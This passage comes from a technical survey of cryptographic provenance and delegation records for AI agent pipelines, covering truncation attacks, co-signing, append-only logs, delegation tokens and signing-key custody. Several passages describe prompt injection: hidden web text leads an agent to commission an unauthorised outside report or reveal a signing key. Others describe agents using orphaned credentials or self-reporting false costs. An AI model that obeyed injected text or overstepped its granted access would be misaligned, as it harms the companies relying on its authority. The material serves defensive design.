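When the agent reaches airline 5, airline 5 sends the chain back to airline 2. Airline 2 computes a new hash, h(*O*₁, *P*₅), and signs a new *O*₂. Airline 5 deletes *O*₃ and *O*₄ and signs its own offer on top of the new *O*₂. Alice receives three valid offers, takes the one at $240, and pays $14 more than she needed to. Airline 5 couldn't read the $226 price, which airline 3 had encrypted to Alice, but removing two competitors could only help airline 5. A signed depth wouldn't have helped Alice, because airline 5 would have signed a depth of 3.

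Suen also describes an attack in which a single dishonest host uses honest ones as unwitting helpers. The attacker cuts the chain back to an early point, replaces Alice's agent with her own, and sends it to the host named in the last remaining link. That host detects nothing wrong, makes an offer and signs it. By repeating this with one host after another, the attacker collects a chain of genuinely signed answers to her own question instead of Alice's. If Alice wanted a house on the beachfront, the attacker could ask the other hosts for houses away from the beachfront, then paste their answers into Alice's agent next to her own beachfront offer.

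Cheng and Wei closed this second hole in 2002. The originator signs a hash of the agent's code and of an identifier unique to that run, and every host checks the incoming chain against the signed hash. In the foundry job, *R*₁ can serve the same purpose because it fixes the text of the planner's request, as long as each company compares the request it received with *R*₁.

### Counter-signatures, and the loop that defeated them

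To stop the two colluding airlines, Cheng and Wei required a second signature on every offer. Airline 1 has to counter-sign airline 2's sealed offer before airline 2 can send the agent on, and it counter-signs only once for each agent. Airline 2 can still write a new offer that names airline 5 as the next stop, but airline 1 will refuse to sign it. Each host also checks that the two hosts before it were different, because a host that sent the agent to itself could counter-sign its own offer.

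The counter-signatures would normally reveal which airlines the agent had visited, so the hosts made them with temporary keys. Each host generated the next host's key pair. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, in *Analysis of a Free Roaming Agent Result-Truncation Defense Scheme* (2004), showed that this way of generating keys broke the scheme when the agent returned to a host it had just left.

Suppose the agent visits airline A, then B, then A again (perhaps to ask for a better price), then C and D. The third offer, which is A's second, needs B's counter-signature. But A generated B's temporary private key and may have kept a copy. If so, after the agent reaches D, A can write a new third offer that names D as the next stop and counter-sign it in B's place. This removes C's offer, and neither the later hosts nor Alice can tell.

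Zhou and colleagues suggested two fixes. Hosts could refuse to send an agent straight back to their predecessor, which is easy because each host knows who that is. Or each host could generate its own temporary key pair and pass only the public key to its predecessor. The predecessor then certifies that key in the counter-signature.

With the second repair, the predecessor can still certify a false key. *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, a second paper from the same year, by Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, addresses this by having each host also include its temporary public key in the part of the offer that it signs and then encrypts to the originator. If A replaces B's key with another, Alice will find two different keys when she decrypts B's offer.

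The repaired protocol resists any two colluders but not three. To remove offers 3 and 4 from the original five, airline 5 would need a new offer from airline 2 and a second counter-signature from airline 1. Zhou and colleagues say that the protocol extends easily to larger groups, and Venkatesan and Chellappan (2010), in *Protecting Free-Roaming Mobile Agent against Multiple Colluded Truncation Attacks*, proposed identity checks, starting from the originator's dummy offer, for the same purpose. Even the two-colluder version has a practical cost, because the previous host must stay reachable after the agent has left and remember every agent it has counter-signed for. (Liu and Yu's co-signed design also has a second signature, but its aim is to prove that a hand-off was authorised.)

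### Seven properties, including privacy

Karjoth and colleagues defined a set of security properties for these chains, and Cheng and Wei extended it. Zhou and colleagues give the full list:

- Data confidentiality: only the originator can read the offers.
- Non-repudiability: a host can't deny its offer once the originator has it.
- Forward privacy: nobody except the originator can work out from the chain which hosts the agent visited.
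- Forward integrity: nobody can modify an offer in the chain.
- Publicly verifiable forward integrity: anyone can check that the chain is intact.
- Insertion defence: nobody can add an offer to the existing ones without detection.
- Truncation defence: nobody can remove an existing offer without detection.

Liu and Yu's records aren't designed for forward privacy, since each one includes its deployer's name. In the foundry job, the reporting firm could see every supplier whose record came with the findings, which the manufacturer might not want.

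Forward privacy conflicts with some of the other properties. Anyone can check the repaired chain because the counter-signatures use temporary keys that carry no names. The hash that commits a host to the next stop includes a random number, so outsiders can't use it to guess the next host. But each host has to verify that the two before it were different, which requires signatures that identify them. The next two hosts on the route therefore learn each host's identity, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge slightly weakens forward privacy.

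### Naming the next recipient

Internet routing has a similar problem. Routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to advertise to their neighbours which networks they can reach and by what path. *A Secure Wireless Routing Protocol Using Enhanced Chain Signatures* (Saxena, 2009) shows how a router can benefit from truncating the path even if every router signs its part.

Suppose messages for router A travel through D, C and B, in that order, and a dishonest router F is connected to D. F receives a list of signed statements: A announces itself, B has a link to A, C has a link to B, and D has a link to C. F deletes everything except A's announcement and adds its own signed claim to have a direct link to A. The shortest route from D to A now appears to go through F, so D sends its traffic for A to F, which can read or discard it.

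Secure BGP prevents this by having each router name the neighbour it is addressing. A signs a statement meant for B, so F can't use it as the start of a different path. The internet's current protocol for signed routes, BGPsec, descends from this design. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard for AI agents, has a comparable rule for delegated permissions. Every step names its recipient, and the verifier must check that the same recipient makes the next delegation.

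In the foundry job, *R*₁ would name the research agent, *R*₂ the reporting firm and *R*₃ the manufacturer. If somebody presented only *R*₁ and *R*₂, the auditor would see that the firm should have produced something and could ask for it. The firm might reply that it never received the findings or that it refused the work, and the auditor couldn't tell from the records alone whether that was true. The audience field in Nennemann's draft already lists intended recipients, so a verifier could compare them with the producer of the next record.

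A missing correction is harder to notice. *R*₃ names the manufacturer, where the job was supposed to end, so a chain that stops there looks complete. As in Alice's case, a signer can always sign again with a different recipient.

For routers, the main drawback is the number of messages. Router C has to know who its neighbours are and sign a separate update for each, instead of broadcasting one to everybody. Saxena considers this impractical for wireless devices that move around. This is easier for agents, because the software that makes a hand-off must already know where to send it. But a research agent that queries ten tools at once would have to name all ten.

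### Chain signatures

Another approach is to use signatures that can't be taken apart. Saxena and Soh (2005), in *One-Way Signature Chaining*, introduced chain signatures, in which several users sign the same message one after another. Adding a link is easy, but removing an intermediate link without removing all of them is computationally infeasible, so an attacker who wants to remove one has to start the chain again.

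Saxena describes the scheme as essentially a combination of verifiably encrypted signatures and aggregate signatures. An aggregate signature compresses many signatures into one. In the version that Boneh, Gentry and colleagues, in *A Survey of Two Signature Aggregation Techniques*, explain, signer *i* has a private key *x*ᵢ and a public key *v*ᵢ = *g*^*x*ᵢ, where *g* is a fixed element of a mathematical group. The signer hashes the message, together with the public key, to another group element *h*ᵢ and computes σᵢ = *h*ᵢ^*x*ᵢ. Anyone can then multiply the signatures together:

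σ = σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₙ

The verifier accepts if e(σ, *g*) = e(*h*₁, *v*₁) · … · e(*h*ₙ, *v*ₙ). The map e is bilinear, which means e(*u*^*a*, *w*^*b*) = e(*u*, *w*)^(*ab*). The equation holds for honest signatures because e(*h*ᵢ^*x*ᵢ, *g*) = e(*h*ᵢ, *g*^*x*ᵢ) = e(*h*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ).

An attacker who has the product σ₁σ₂σ₃ and wants σ₁σ₂ can divide out σ₃ if they have it. Otherwise, they would have to separate the factors. Coron and Naccache proved that recovering the individual signatures is as hard as the computational Diffie-Hellman problem, which is to compute *h*^*a* given *g*, *g*^*a* and *h*. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve this problem on an ordinary computer in the groups that designers use.

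Saxena and Soh's scheme is secure under this same assumption, in groups with a bilinear map. According to the abstract of the journal version, Saxena and Soh (2008), the proof is in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if its outputs were perfectly random. Because link records differ, agents would need the variant from Saxena's 2009 paper, in which each signer can sign a different message.

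### Comparison with sequential aggregates

Sequential aggregate signatures also compress a chain into one signature, but they don't protect its end. Each signer has a function πᵢ that anyone can compute but only the signer can reverse, as in the RSA cryptosystem. Signer *i* takes the previous aggregate and computes

σᵢ = πᵢ⁻¹(*h*ᵢ · σᵢ₋₁)

where *h*ᵢ is a hash of all the messages and public keys so far. To verify the result, anyone computes σᵢ₋₁ = πᵢ(σᵢ) / *h*ᵢ and repeats this until only the number 1 is left. Boneh and colleagues compare the structure to an onion.

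Each intermediate value computed during verification is a valid aggregate for a shorter chain, so anyone who can verify the full chain can truncate it by stopping early. Removing a middle link fails because later signers hashed it. Chain signatures prevent both kinds of removal by an attacker who has only the finished chain. Saxena notes that the security definitions for the earlier aggregate schemes didn't consider this kind of forgery.

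Both kinds keep the signature short, though the verifier still needs all the messages. An RSA-based aggregate is as long as one RSA signature. At the security level in Boneh and colleagues' survey, that is 1,024 bits, compared with 170 for a signature built on bilinear maps. A chain signature that consists of a single group element, like the aggregates it builds on, would also take 170 bits. These sizes are too small for present-day use.

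The saving would matter little in an agent pipeline. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, while the linked-list evidence in Liu and Yu's live test took 1,868 bytes per task, mostly for record fields, which signature aggregation can't compress. An aggregate may even be longer than separate signatures when the chain is short. *Sequential aggregate signatures with lazy verification from trapdoor permutations* compared an RSA-style aggregate with the algorithms proposed for BGPsec and found it considerably shorter than separate RSA signatures. But with few signers, separate elliptic-curve (ECDSA) signatures were shorter than the aggregate.

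Routers have more to gain because they store so many paths. *APVAS* (2020) combines sequential aggregates, which protect the order within a path, with general aggregates, which save memory. *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007) describes ordered multisignatures. These also attest to the order of signing and have a fixed length, but all signers must sign the same message.

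The more serious limitation of chain signatures is that many people see the chain before it is finished. Airline 2 can save the signature as it stood after the second offer and give it to airline 5, which adds its own link. The resulting chain omits offers 3 and 4, and nobody had to separate any signatures to make it. Saxena's security definition doesn't count this as a forgery, because it excludes chains that the attacker can build from signatures and keys already obtained. In the wireless example, F is too far away to hear the earlier broadcasts, so it doesn't get the shorter versions. Distance doesn't stop the purchasing manager, because the manufacturer received the chain ending in *R*₃ an hour before the correction arrived.

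### Declaring the steps in advance

A verifier who knows beforehand which steps a job must contain can check for a signed record of each one. in-toto, a system for securing the software build process, uses a signed layout that lists the steps and the keys that may sign for each. If the layout requires a test run and there is no signed record of one, verification fails, even if the remaining records are consistent with each other.

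This is a strong defence for software builds, which follow the same steps every time. But an AI planner often chooses its next step only after seeing the last result. Liu and Yu contrast in-toto's fixed layout with their own setting, where deployers create delegations on demand. A layout that lists every step takes away the agents' useful freedom to choose what to do next, but verifiers can't use a layout that allows any step to detect a missing one.

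A partial layout may be a reasonable compromise. Suen's thesis deals with mobile agents whose owner knows some of the stops at departure and leaves the rest to the agent. The manufacturer could require every supplier report to include a database result and an independent check of its figures, and let the agents add whatever else they need. The auditor would then notice a missing check, but would still not notice the missing correction, because nobody plans corrections in advance.

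### Logs and witnesses

The remaining approach keeps evidence of each link where the people handling the chain can't reach it. Suen describes an early version that Vigna proposed for mobile agents. A host sends a signed receipt to a trusted third party when the agent arrives, and another when the agent is about to leave. The second receipt names the next host and includes hashes of the agent's state and of the steps it carried out. If somebody later removes a host's results, the third party still has the receipts. Suen objects that the whole process fails if the third party fails.

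An append-only log reduces how much any one party must be trusted. The operator adds entries but never changes or deletes them, puts their hashes in a Merkle tree, and regularly signs the root together with the number of entries. The operator can then prove that *R*₄ is in a log of *n* entries by supplying about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log, one with *R*₄ and one without, and show the auditor the second. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this by each storing the last root they signed. When the operator publishes a new root, it must also prove that the new tree contains all the old entries in their old order, which again takes only a few hashes. Each witness checks this proof before signing the new root. An auditor who accepts only roots with enough witness signatures can be fooled only if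 several witnesses have signed incompatible versions or failed to check the proof.

The 20 hashes show that a record is present, but the auditor needs to know that no others are missing. The auditor could download the entire log and search it for anything that contains the hash of *R*₃, but it is more practical for the operator to keep a second Merkle tree, sorted by job identifier or by parent hash. If two entries are adjacent in a sorted tree, nothing lies between them, so the operator can prove that a list of results is complete. Sorting by job requires a signed job identifier in every record, so Liu and Yu's prototype would need an extra field.

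This works only if the records get into the log. A recipient can enforce this by refusing any work that arrives without a proof of inclusion. Airline 4, for example, would have demanded such a proof for the $226 offer before accepting Alice's agent. Even without that rule, airline 3 would want to log its own offer so that Alice sees it. Alice could then look up her agent's identifier and find five offers, though the agent had brought back only three, however many of the other airlines had colluded. This is much better than counter-signatures, which fail once the colluding group is large enough.

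In exchange, every company in the job has to agree on a log and its witnesses, and each hand-off may have to wait for them. Liu and Yu designed for settings with no public log. The log also reduces privacy. Even if it contains only hashes, the timing and volume of its entries may show competitors that the manufacturer is researching a new supplier, and anyone can count the steps if the job identifiers are visible.

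## Proving that a hand-off was authorised

A log preserves false and genuine records alike. Suppose a thief has stolen the reporting firm's signing key and obtained fresh copies of *R*₁ and *R*₂. The thief writes a second report warmly recommending the foundry, then makes a link record for it. This record names the reporting firm as producer, declares a depth of 3 and contains the hash of *R*₂. The thief signs it with the firm's key.

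An auditor who sees these records for the first time will accept them, because the signature matches the firm's registered key, the hash points to a genuine record, and the depth is correct. The manufacturer appears to have commissioned a report it knows nothing about. The manufacturer's own verifier might reject the chain because it has already recorded the nonce in *R*₂, but the auditor's verifier keeps a separate list of nonces. The firm could also do this with its own key, for instance to claim payment for work nobody ordered.

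Liu and Yu point out that the hash chain has worked correctly here. But it contains no statement from the manufacturer approving this particular child, and neither does the Merkle variant.

### Two signatures on one hand-off

Their third design requires a co-signature, a second signature on the hand-off from the company that handed the work over. For the foundry report, it works as follows:

1. The writer agent finishes the report. The firm's runtime fills in *R*₃ but leaves its list of hand-off signatures empty. Call this version *R̄*₃.
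2. The runtime combines *R̄*₃ with the hash of the parent record and a fixed label, and puts the result in canonical form: *M* = C(label, SHA-256(C(*R*₂)), *R̄*₃).
3. The manufacturer and the firm each sign *M*, which Liu and Yu call the edge manifest.
4. The runtime places both signatures in the list, and the firm signs the completed record in the usual way.

The signature list has to be empty in step 2 because it is part of the record that both companies sign, and neither can sign a text that already contains its own signature. All the other fields stay in place, including the producer, output hash, expiry time, nonce and list of required co-signers. The thief therefore can't copy the manufacturer's signature from the genuine report to the false one, because the two reports have different hashes and so different manifests. The label identifies the protocol, so nobody can present the signature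 as approval of something else in another system.

The verifier compares the producer of each record with the producer of its parent record. If they are different deployers, it rebuilds *M* from the two records and checks both signatures. The step from the planner to the research agent stays within the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's signature is enough.

The verifier has to enforce this rule whatever a record's stated format. A thief with the firm's key can write an ordinary linked-list record, which has no place for a co-signature, so a verifier that accepted both formats between companies would leave the original gap open.

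The manufacturer can't sign in advance, because *M* contains the hash of a report that doesn't exist yet. Its signing service must therefore be reachable when the firm releases the report. If the service rejects the request or doesn't respond in time, the hand-off fails. Liu and Yu suggest that deployers could use plain linked records for internal steps and queue co-signature requests.

They leave open how the manufacturer should decide whether to sign. A service that signs whatever a registered firm sends would be little use, because the thief could ask it for a signature. At a minimum, the service needs a list of the jobs the manufacturer has handed out, and it should approve only as many reports as the manufacturer ordered. The service receives only a hash of the report, so its approval is no evidence that the delivery figure is correct.

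### What the proof covers

Liu and Yu define the security of co-signing as a game. A challenger creates keys for all the deployers and gives the attacker one child's private key. The attacker may also collect other deployers' signatures on genuine hand-offs. The attacker wins by getting the verifier to accept a hand-off between two companies even though the parent's key is safe and the parent never signed that manifest.

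With the linked list or the Merkle variant, the attacker always wins because the parent signs nothing. With co-signing, an accepted hand-off must contain the parent's signature on its manifest. If the parent didn't make that signature, the attacker has forged it, which the signature scheme is supposed to make infeasible. The attacker might instead try to reuse an existing signature by finding a second parent record with the same hash as the first, but that would require a collision in SHA-256.

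The proof is short because most of it follows from the verifier's rule. It shows that the parent's key signed the hand-off, but not whether the parent had good reason to sign, or whether a deployer has recently revoked that key without the verifier receiving the update.

The outcome depends on which keys the attacker holds:

| Stolen or misused key | Attacker's aim | Linked list or Merkle | Co-signed |
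|---|---|---|---|
| Child's (reporting firm) | attach a report to a parent that never approved it | accepted | rejected |
| Parent's (manufacturer) | change the findings after the report refers to them | rejected | rejected |
| One deployer's own | rewrite all its records at the end of the chain | accepted | accepted |
| Both | invent a hand-off between the two companies | accepted | accepted |

All three designs resist the theft of the parent's key in the second row, because the firm has already signed the hash of the original findings. None resists an attacker with both keys or two companies that collude, because either can produce exactly the records that two honest companies would have produced. To detect this, an auditor would need evidence from somebody else, such as a log entry that conflicts with the invented history.

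No design detects a deployer rewriting the records of its own internal steps either, because nobody else signs those steps. If the firm's writer agent passes its draft to the firm's own proofreading agent, the firm can later replace the proofreader's record with a newly signed one. But the firm can't replace the writer's record without the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer signed a manifest containing the hash of the writer's text. Co-signing therefore protects the first record after each company boundary, whereas the linked list doesn't protect that record if it is the last one.

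### What co-signing costs

Liu and Yu ran their live test on a single laptop, with separate programs for the parent, the child agent and an MCP tool server. For each task, the parent read the child's agent card and sent it a request over A2A. The child called the tool, and a local Llama 3.1 model wrote the text. Depending on the condition, the child returned the text without evidence, with a linked-list record or with a co-signed record. After ten warm-up tasks for each condition, they ran 30 more and rotated the order of the conditions.

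| Condition | Mean time | 95th percentile | Size of evidence | Claim signed only with the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 770.8 ms | 846.0 ms | none | nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 941.1 ms | 1,868 bytes | accepted |
| Co-signed | 813.1 ms | 927.7 ms | 2,096 bytes | rejected |

The simpler linked list was slower than the co-signed design, so the averages mostly reflect random variation and don't measure the time co-signing adds. Liu and Yu's timings of the separate operations are more useful. The child took 11.6 milliseconds on average to issue a co-signed record, and complete verification took 16.7 milliseconds. The total of about 28 milliseconds is a small part of each task.

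The last column reports one controlled attack, and Liu and Yu don't present it as a success rate. The result follows from the verifier's rule, so the test mainly confirms that their program applies that rule in a working pipeline.

In a separate benchmark with five-step chains, checking the ancestry took about twenty times as long with co-signing as with the linked list, but still only half a millisecond (499.2 microseconds). This excludes checking each record's main signature.

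A test on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives some idea of the delay when the signers are on different machines. Liu and Yu placed the parent's signer, the child's signer and a coordinator that had only public keys in three availability zones, which are physically separate groups of data centres. All 1,000 co-signed paths passed verification. Issuing the records took 3.651 milliseconds on average, and verifying them took 5.015 milliseconds. The system also rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked child key, and it issued nothing when the parent refused to sign.

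The machines behind these figures communicated over private addresses and did not use several things that a real hand-off would need: TLS, a key management service to make the signatures, a language model and a company's authorisation service. Two companies on the public internet would probably wait longer for the co-signature, though the extra delay may be small compared with the time a planner already spends waiting for a language model.

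### Tokens that carry a person's authority

A co-signature shows that the manufacturer's software approved the firm's report, but not that anyone at the manufacturer allowed the software to commission reports from outside firms. Several protocols address this by recording a person's permission in a token and adding an entry at each hand-off.

Human Delegation Provenance, the protocol that *HDP* proposes, begins with a purchasing manager, say, who wants to know whether the foundry delivers on time. The manager's system issues a token with these parts:

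- a header with a token number, times of issue and expiry, and the number of the current session
- the principal, meaning the person who gives permission, under a name, email address or opaque identifier
- the scope, which states the purpose in ordinary language, the confidentiality of the data, and whether agents may send data over the network and store it (it can also list permitted tools and limit the number of hand-offs)
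- the chain, which is empty at first
- a signature over all of the above

Each agent adds a numbered hop to the chain, with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on hop *n* covers

[root signature, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, hopₙ without its signature]

The earlier hops in this list keep their signatures. The new hop has no signature yet, for the same reason that Liu and Yu empty their signature list. Changing an earlier hop invalidates every later hop.

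A recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the first signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the limit on hops and the session number, in that order. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time, so it can run these checks offline.

In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key signs every hop, so a hop proves only that the issuer recorded a step, not that the named agent took it. The design is also awkward between companies, because the reporting firm would have to ask the manufacturer to sign each hop or else hold the manufacturer's private key, which would be reckless. Version 0.2 is supposed to give agents their own keys. The chain also has a familiar weakness, in that the last hop could be removed and no later signature would expose the removal.

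*HDP* presents the chain as a way to detect prompt injection after the event. If an injected instruction leads an agent to act without adding a hop, an auditor can notice the gap. But the agent might add a genuine hop with an innocent summary, and the signatures would still verify. The protocol also doesn't check whether an action fits the stated purpose. A purpose such as "Find out whether the foundry delivers on time" might or might not cover paying another company for a report, and another program or a person has to decide.

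*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which states permissions in a form that a program can check. Its tokens for longer chains consist of signed blocks. The first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. Whenever an agent hands work on, it adds a block naming the recipient and giving a reason, and signs the block with its own key. The recipient may receive fewer permissions than the agent has, but never more.

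For the foundry job, the manager's system might permit database queries, web reading and outside reports, with a budget of $5. The planner gives the research agent all three permissions but only $2. The research agent gives the firm's writer permission only to read the web, with a budget of 50 cents. If the writer queries the vendor's database, the database server rejects the query because the last block doesn't permit it. A later block can't restore the permission, because the server applies the limits in all the blocks together.

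The budget limits each token separately and does not go down as an agent spends. If the research agent gives ten sub-agents 50 cents each, every token may be valid even though the total is $5, more than the agent's own $2 budget. Prakash leaves the running total to the software that hosts the agents.

After finishing the work, an agent may add a completion block with a hash of the result and the actual cost. The agent reports these itself, so a false cost or a hash of the wrong text can still carry a valid signature. The agent that delegated the work or an outside reviewer can also check the result and sign, but version 1 doesn't require either to do so.

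Long-lived agents publish their keys in a signed document on their organisation's website. Prakash expects the signature to expose a forgery if an attacker takes over the website. However, the attacker could publish a new key and sign the new document with it. Only a verifier that had kept the old key, or obtained it elsewhere, would notice the change.

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and the protocol's verifier rejected all 600 attempts. Plain signed tokens failed to stop two of the six, a delegation beyond the permitted depth and a delegation with no stated reason. Plain tokens contain no rules about either, so they were certain to fail these two tests. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2,749. Prakash measured this on one machine, and the figure doesn't include traffic between organisations.

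### Actor claims in OAuth

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard under which an authorisation server issues tokens that let a program act for a user. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from 2020, allows a program to exchange the token it received for one that the next service will accept. The new token can record who is acting through a field called `act`, and each `act` field can contain an earlier one:

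```
"sub": "purchasing-manager",
"act": { "sub": "writer-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "research-agent" } }
```

This token carries the manager's authority. The writer agent is using it now, and the research agent used it before. The outermost actor is always the current one.

A service that receives the token must decide on access from the main fields and the current actor alone. The standard calls the earlier actors in the nested list "informational only", so they serve as a history for people and auditors to read. For example, the vendor's database may refuse a request because of the writer agent, but not because of the research agent one step back.

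The authorisation server signs the whole token and the research agent doesn't sign its own entry, so a reader has to trust that the server recorded the history correctly. An exchange may involve one token for the user and another for the actor. If the server checks each separately, a dishonest intermediary could carry out a splice before the server signs, by submitting the manager's token from the foundry job with an actor's token from a different job. Both tokens are genuine, so the server would sign a delegation that never took place.

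The standard partly addresses this with a field called `may_act`, which names who may act for the user. The server can compare it with the actor in the request. But general permission for the writer agent to act for the manager wouldn't show that the manager approved this particular job.

Several drafts from 2026 try to strengthen the chain. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that `act` captures only the identity of each actor. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) tries to make the field consistent across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also lacks common rules for extending and checking a path over repeated exchanges. They define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the path.

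*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, covers hand-offs between companies. When the manufacturer's agent calls the reporting firm, the firm has to judge a permission that rests on the manufacturer's trust anchor, often without a prior agreement. According to the draft, the rule against widening permissions also frequently depends on the issuer's own policy, so an outsider can't check it from the token.

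### Authority and output in the foundry job

Suppose every permission in the job was valid. The manager allowed the research agent to commission a report, the agent stayed within its budget, and the firm used only permitted tools, but the firm's model wrote 97 instead of 79. The permissions would have been the same if it had written 79, so the manager can't find the error by examining them. The manager needs the output chain, which shows that the findings contained 79 and the firm's report contained 97.

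Suppose the manager had allowed only database queries and web reading, but hidden text on the foundry's page causes the research agent to commission a favourable report from an outside firm. The manufacturer's runtime signs the findings, sends them out and later co-signs the report, because the agent's order is on its list of jobs. The output chain is complete and every signature is genuine. An authority token would show that the order was unauthorised, because the token doesn't permit outside reports.

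The authority chain and the output chain can also run in opposite directions. The research agent authorises the query to the vendor's database, so it comes before the vendor in the authority chain. But the findings depend on the database result, so the result comes before them in the output chain. Co-signing suits the authority chain. It would be strange to ask the vendor to approve everything its customers write from its data, and the foundry's web server is unlikely to respond to such a request.

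The schemes also differ in who signs for a hand-off:

| Scheme | Who signs | Does the signature cover the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed linked list | the company that receives the work | yes |
| Co-signed design | both companies | yes |
| Human Delegation Provenance 0.1 | the issuer of the token | no |
| Agent Identity Protocol, delegation block | the agent that hands the work over | no |
| OAuth token exchange | the authorisation server | no |

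The Agent Identity Protocol requires the parent's consent before the work begins, so the parent can go offline afterwards. But the consent doesn't cover any particular text, so someone who steals the writer agent's key and token could report any result under that permission until the token expires. The co-signed design, by contrast, would require the manufacturer to approve the result's hash.

A designer who needs both kinds of evidence could put the token's hash in each link record. Liu and Yu's records have optional policy fields that might hold it, and both companies would sign it as part of *M*. An auditor could then follow the 97 back to the firm and also see under whose permission the firm was working. (*Proof-Carrying Messages*, a scheme for checking what components claim to have done, also uses chains of grants.)

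### Work on a standard for delegation records

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposed in May that the IETF develop common records for this purpose. The same month, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to discuss forming a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's history.

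A revised draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, followed on 7 September. It drops "AI" from the title and presents the design as a general one for complex delegated work. The AUDIT session took place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Such a session can recommend forming a working group, but the IETF's leadership has to approve it separately. In mid-November the architecture was still an individual draft that no group had adopted.

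The draft proposes separate records for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. A delegation record names the agent giving authority, the agent receiving it, and the scope and limits of that authority. In the draft's example, one agent lets another send email for half an hour. A shared trace number and a reference to the previous event connect this record to the others. Both are ordinary identifiers, so the integrity of the history depends on signatures and logs elsewhere in the architecture.

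Kühlewind and Birkholz don't want to rely on an agent's account of its own behaviour. The vendor's server would record the database query as it arrived, and an auditing service separate from the agents would sign the records and submit them to an append-only log. They also allow each company to run its own store and exchange records with its partners, but this requires trusting the company more. Even the full design can't help if the vendor refuses to record the query, or if the operators in every role collude.

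Most of the exact formats haven't been defined yet. One proposed task is to define how the signed chain in an OAuth token relates to a simpler list of actors in the audit records. Until somebody settles that, two companies could both follow the architecture and still produce records that their software can't compare.

Privacy may be harder to settle than the formats. Flanagan warns that delegation records could reveal what a person was trying to achieve, what constraints they set and which decisions they were willing to leave to an agent. The manufacturer's records might likewise show the vendor which manager is considering a new foundry. The draft suggests replacing the list of earlier actors with an opaque identifier when work leaves a company. Only the manufacturer would then know whom the identifier stands for, so an auditor would need its cooperation to trace the job back to the manager.

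## Who holds the key, and what the signer's name stands for

Suppose an auditor has traced the 97 to the final report and found that it was signed with the reporting firm's key. The value of that finding depends on who could have used the key and whether the firm's name stands for the whole company, one of its services, or a single program running that morning.

### Keeping the key away from the model

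A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. If the research agent had the signing key in its prompt, hidden text on the foundry's page could include an instruction to reveal the key. If the model filled in the link record, the same text could lead it to name another agent as the producer or declare a false depth. Liu and Yu therefore have the runtime hold the key and fill in the record.

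An agent may still be able to reach a signing key that is kept out of its prompt, because many agents can run commands or read files on the machine that hosts them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says developers often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a signing key would be just as exposed. NIST also expects that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access.

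A separate service can hold the key and return signatures without releasing it. But if any program on the machine can ask for a signature on any text, an agent that can run commands can ask too, and nobody needs to steal the key. The service should accept requests only from the runtime, and the runtime should build each record from the bytes it actually sent. (*Proof-Carrying Messages* uses a signer that is independent of the agent.)

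Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes a case, cited by NIST, in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. NIST's guidelines recommend limiting what each key can be used for, so a key for link records should sign nothing else.

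These measures protect the reporting firm from its own agent, but they don't protect the manufacturer from the firm, which controls the runtime and can make it sign anything.

### What a key can identify

A company can use one key for everything it signs, or give a separate key to each service or each running copy of a program. It can also certify a particular combination of model, prompt and tools. In the foundry job, these choices would tell the auditor different things about *R*₃:

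| The key or certificate stands for | What the auditor learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| the reporting firm | the firm's systems released the report | which service and which machine |
| the firm's writer service | the report came from that service | which copy, and which model it used that day |
| one running copy | which process released the report | which model and prompt it was using |
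| a combination of model, prompt and tools | which setup the firm declared | which copy ran, and whether it used that setup |

Suppose the firm runs 20 copies of the writer and a fault on one machine swaps digits. An engineer might have to search 20 logs if every copy signs with the company's key, but a separate key for each copy would identify the machine. If a badly worded prompt caused the error instead, all 20 copies would be affected, and the auditor would want to know the setup to find every other report written with that prompt.

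In Liu and Yu's records, the deployer uses its key to sign the names of the agent system and the running copy, so both names are the deployer's own claims. Giving each running copy its own key is only a limited improvement, because the deployer issues the keys and could issue one for a copy that never ran. The main benefit of separate keys is that a thief who breaks into one machine can't sign for the others.

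The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) combines two of these levels. Each agent gets its own short-lived identity, tied to claims such as the signature of its current code and model, and services check the identity and the claims at every critical operation. Prompts are harder to include because developers edit them often and each edit would require a new certificate. A designer could instead leave the certificate unchanged and have the runtime sign a hash of the prompt in each record.

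The standards groups haven't settled this either. Flanagan reports that a joint session at IETF 127 discussed how OAuth's client identifiers have blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. The difference matters more when agents start subagents. If the writer starts a subagent to check its figures, the vendor's database may need to identify the software that is calling, identify the agent that started it, or only check whether it has permission.

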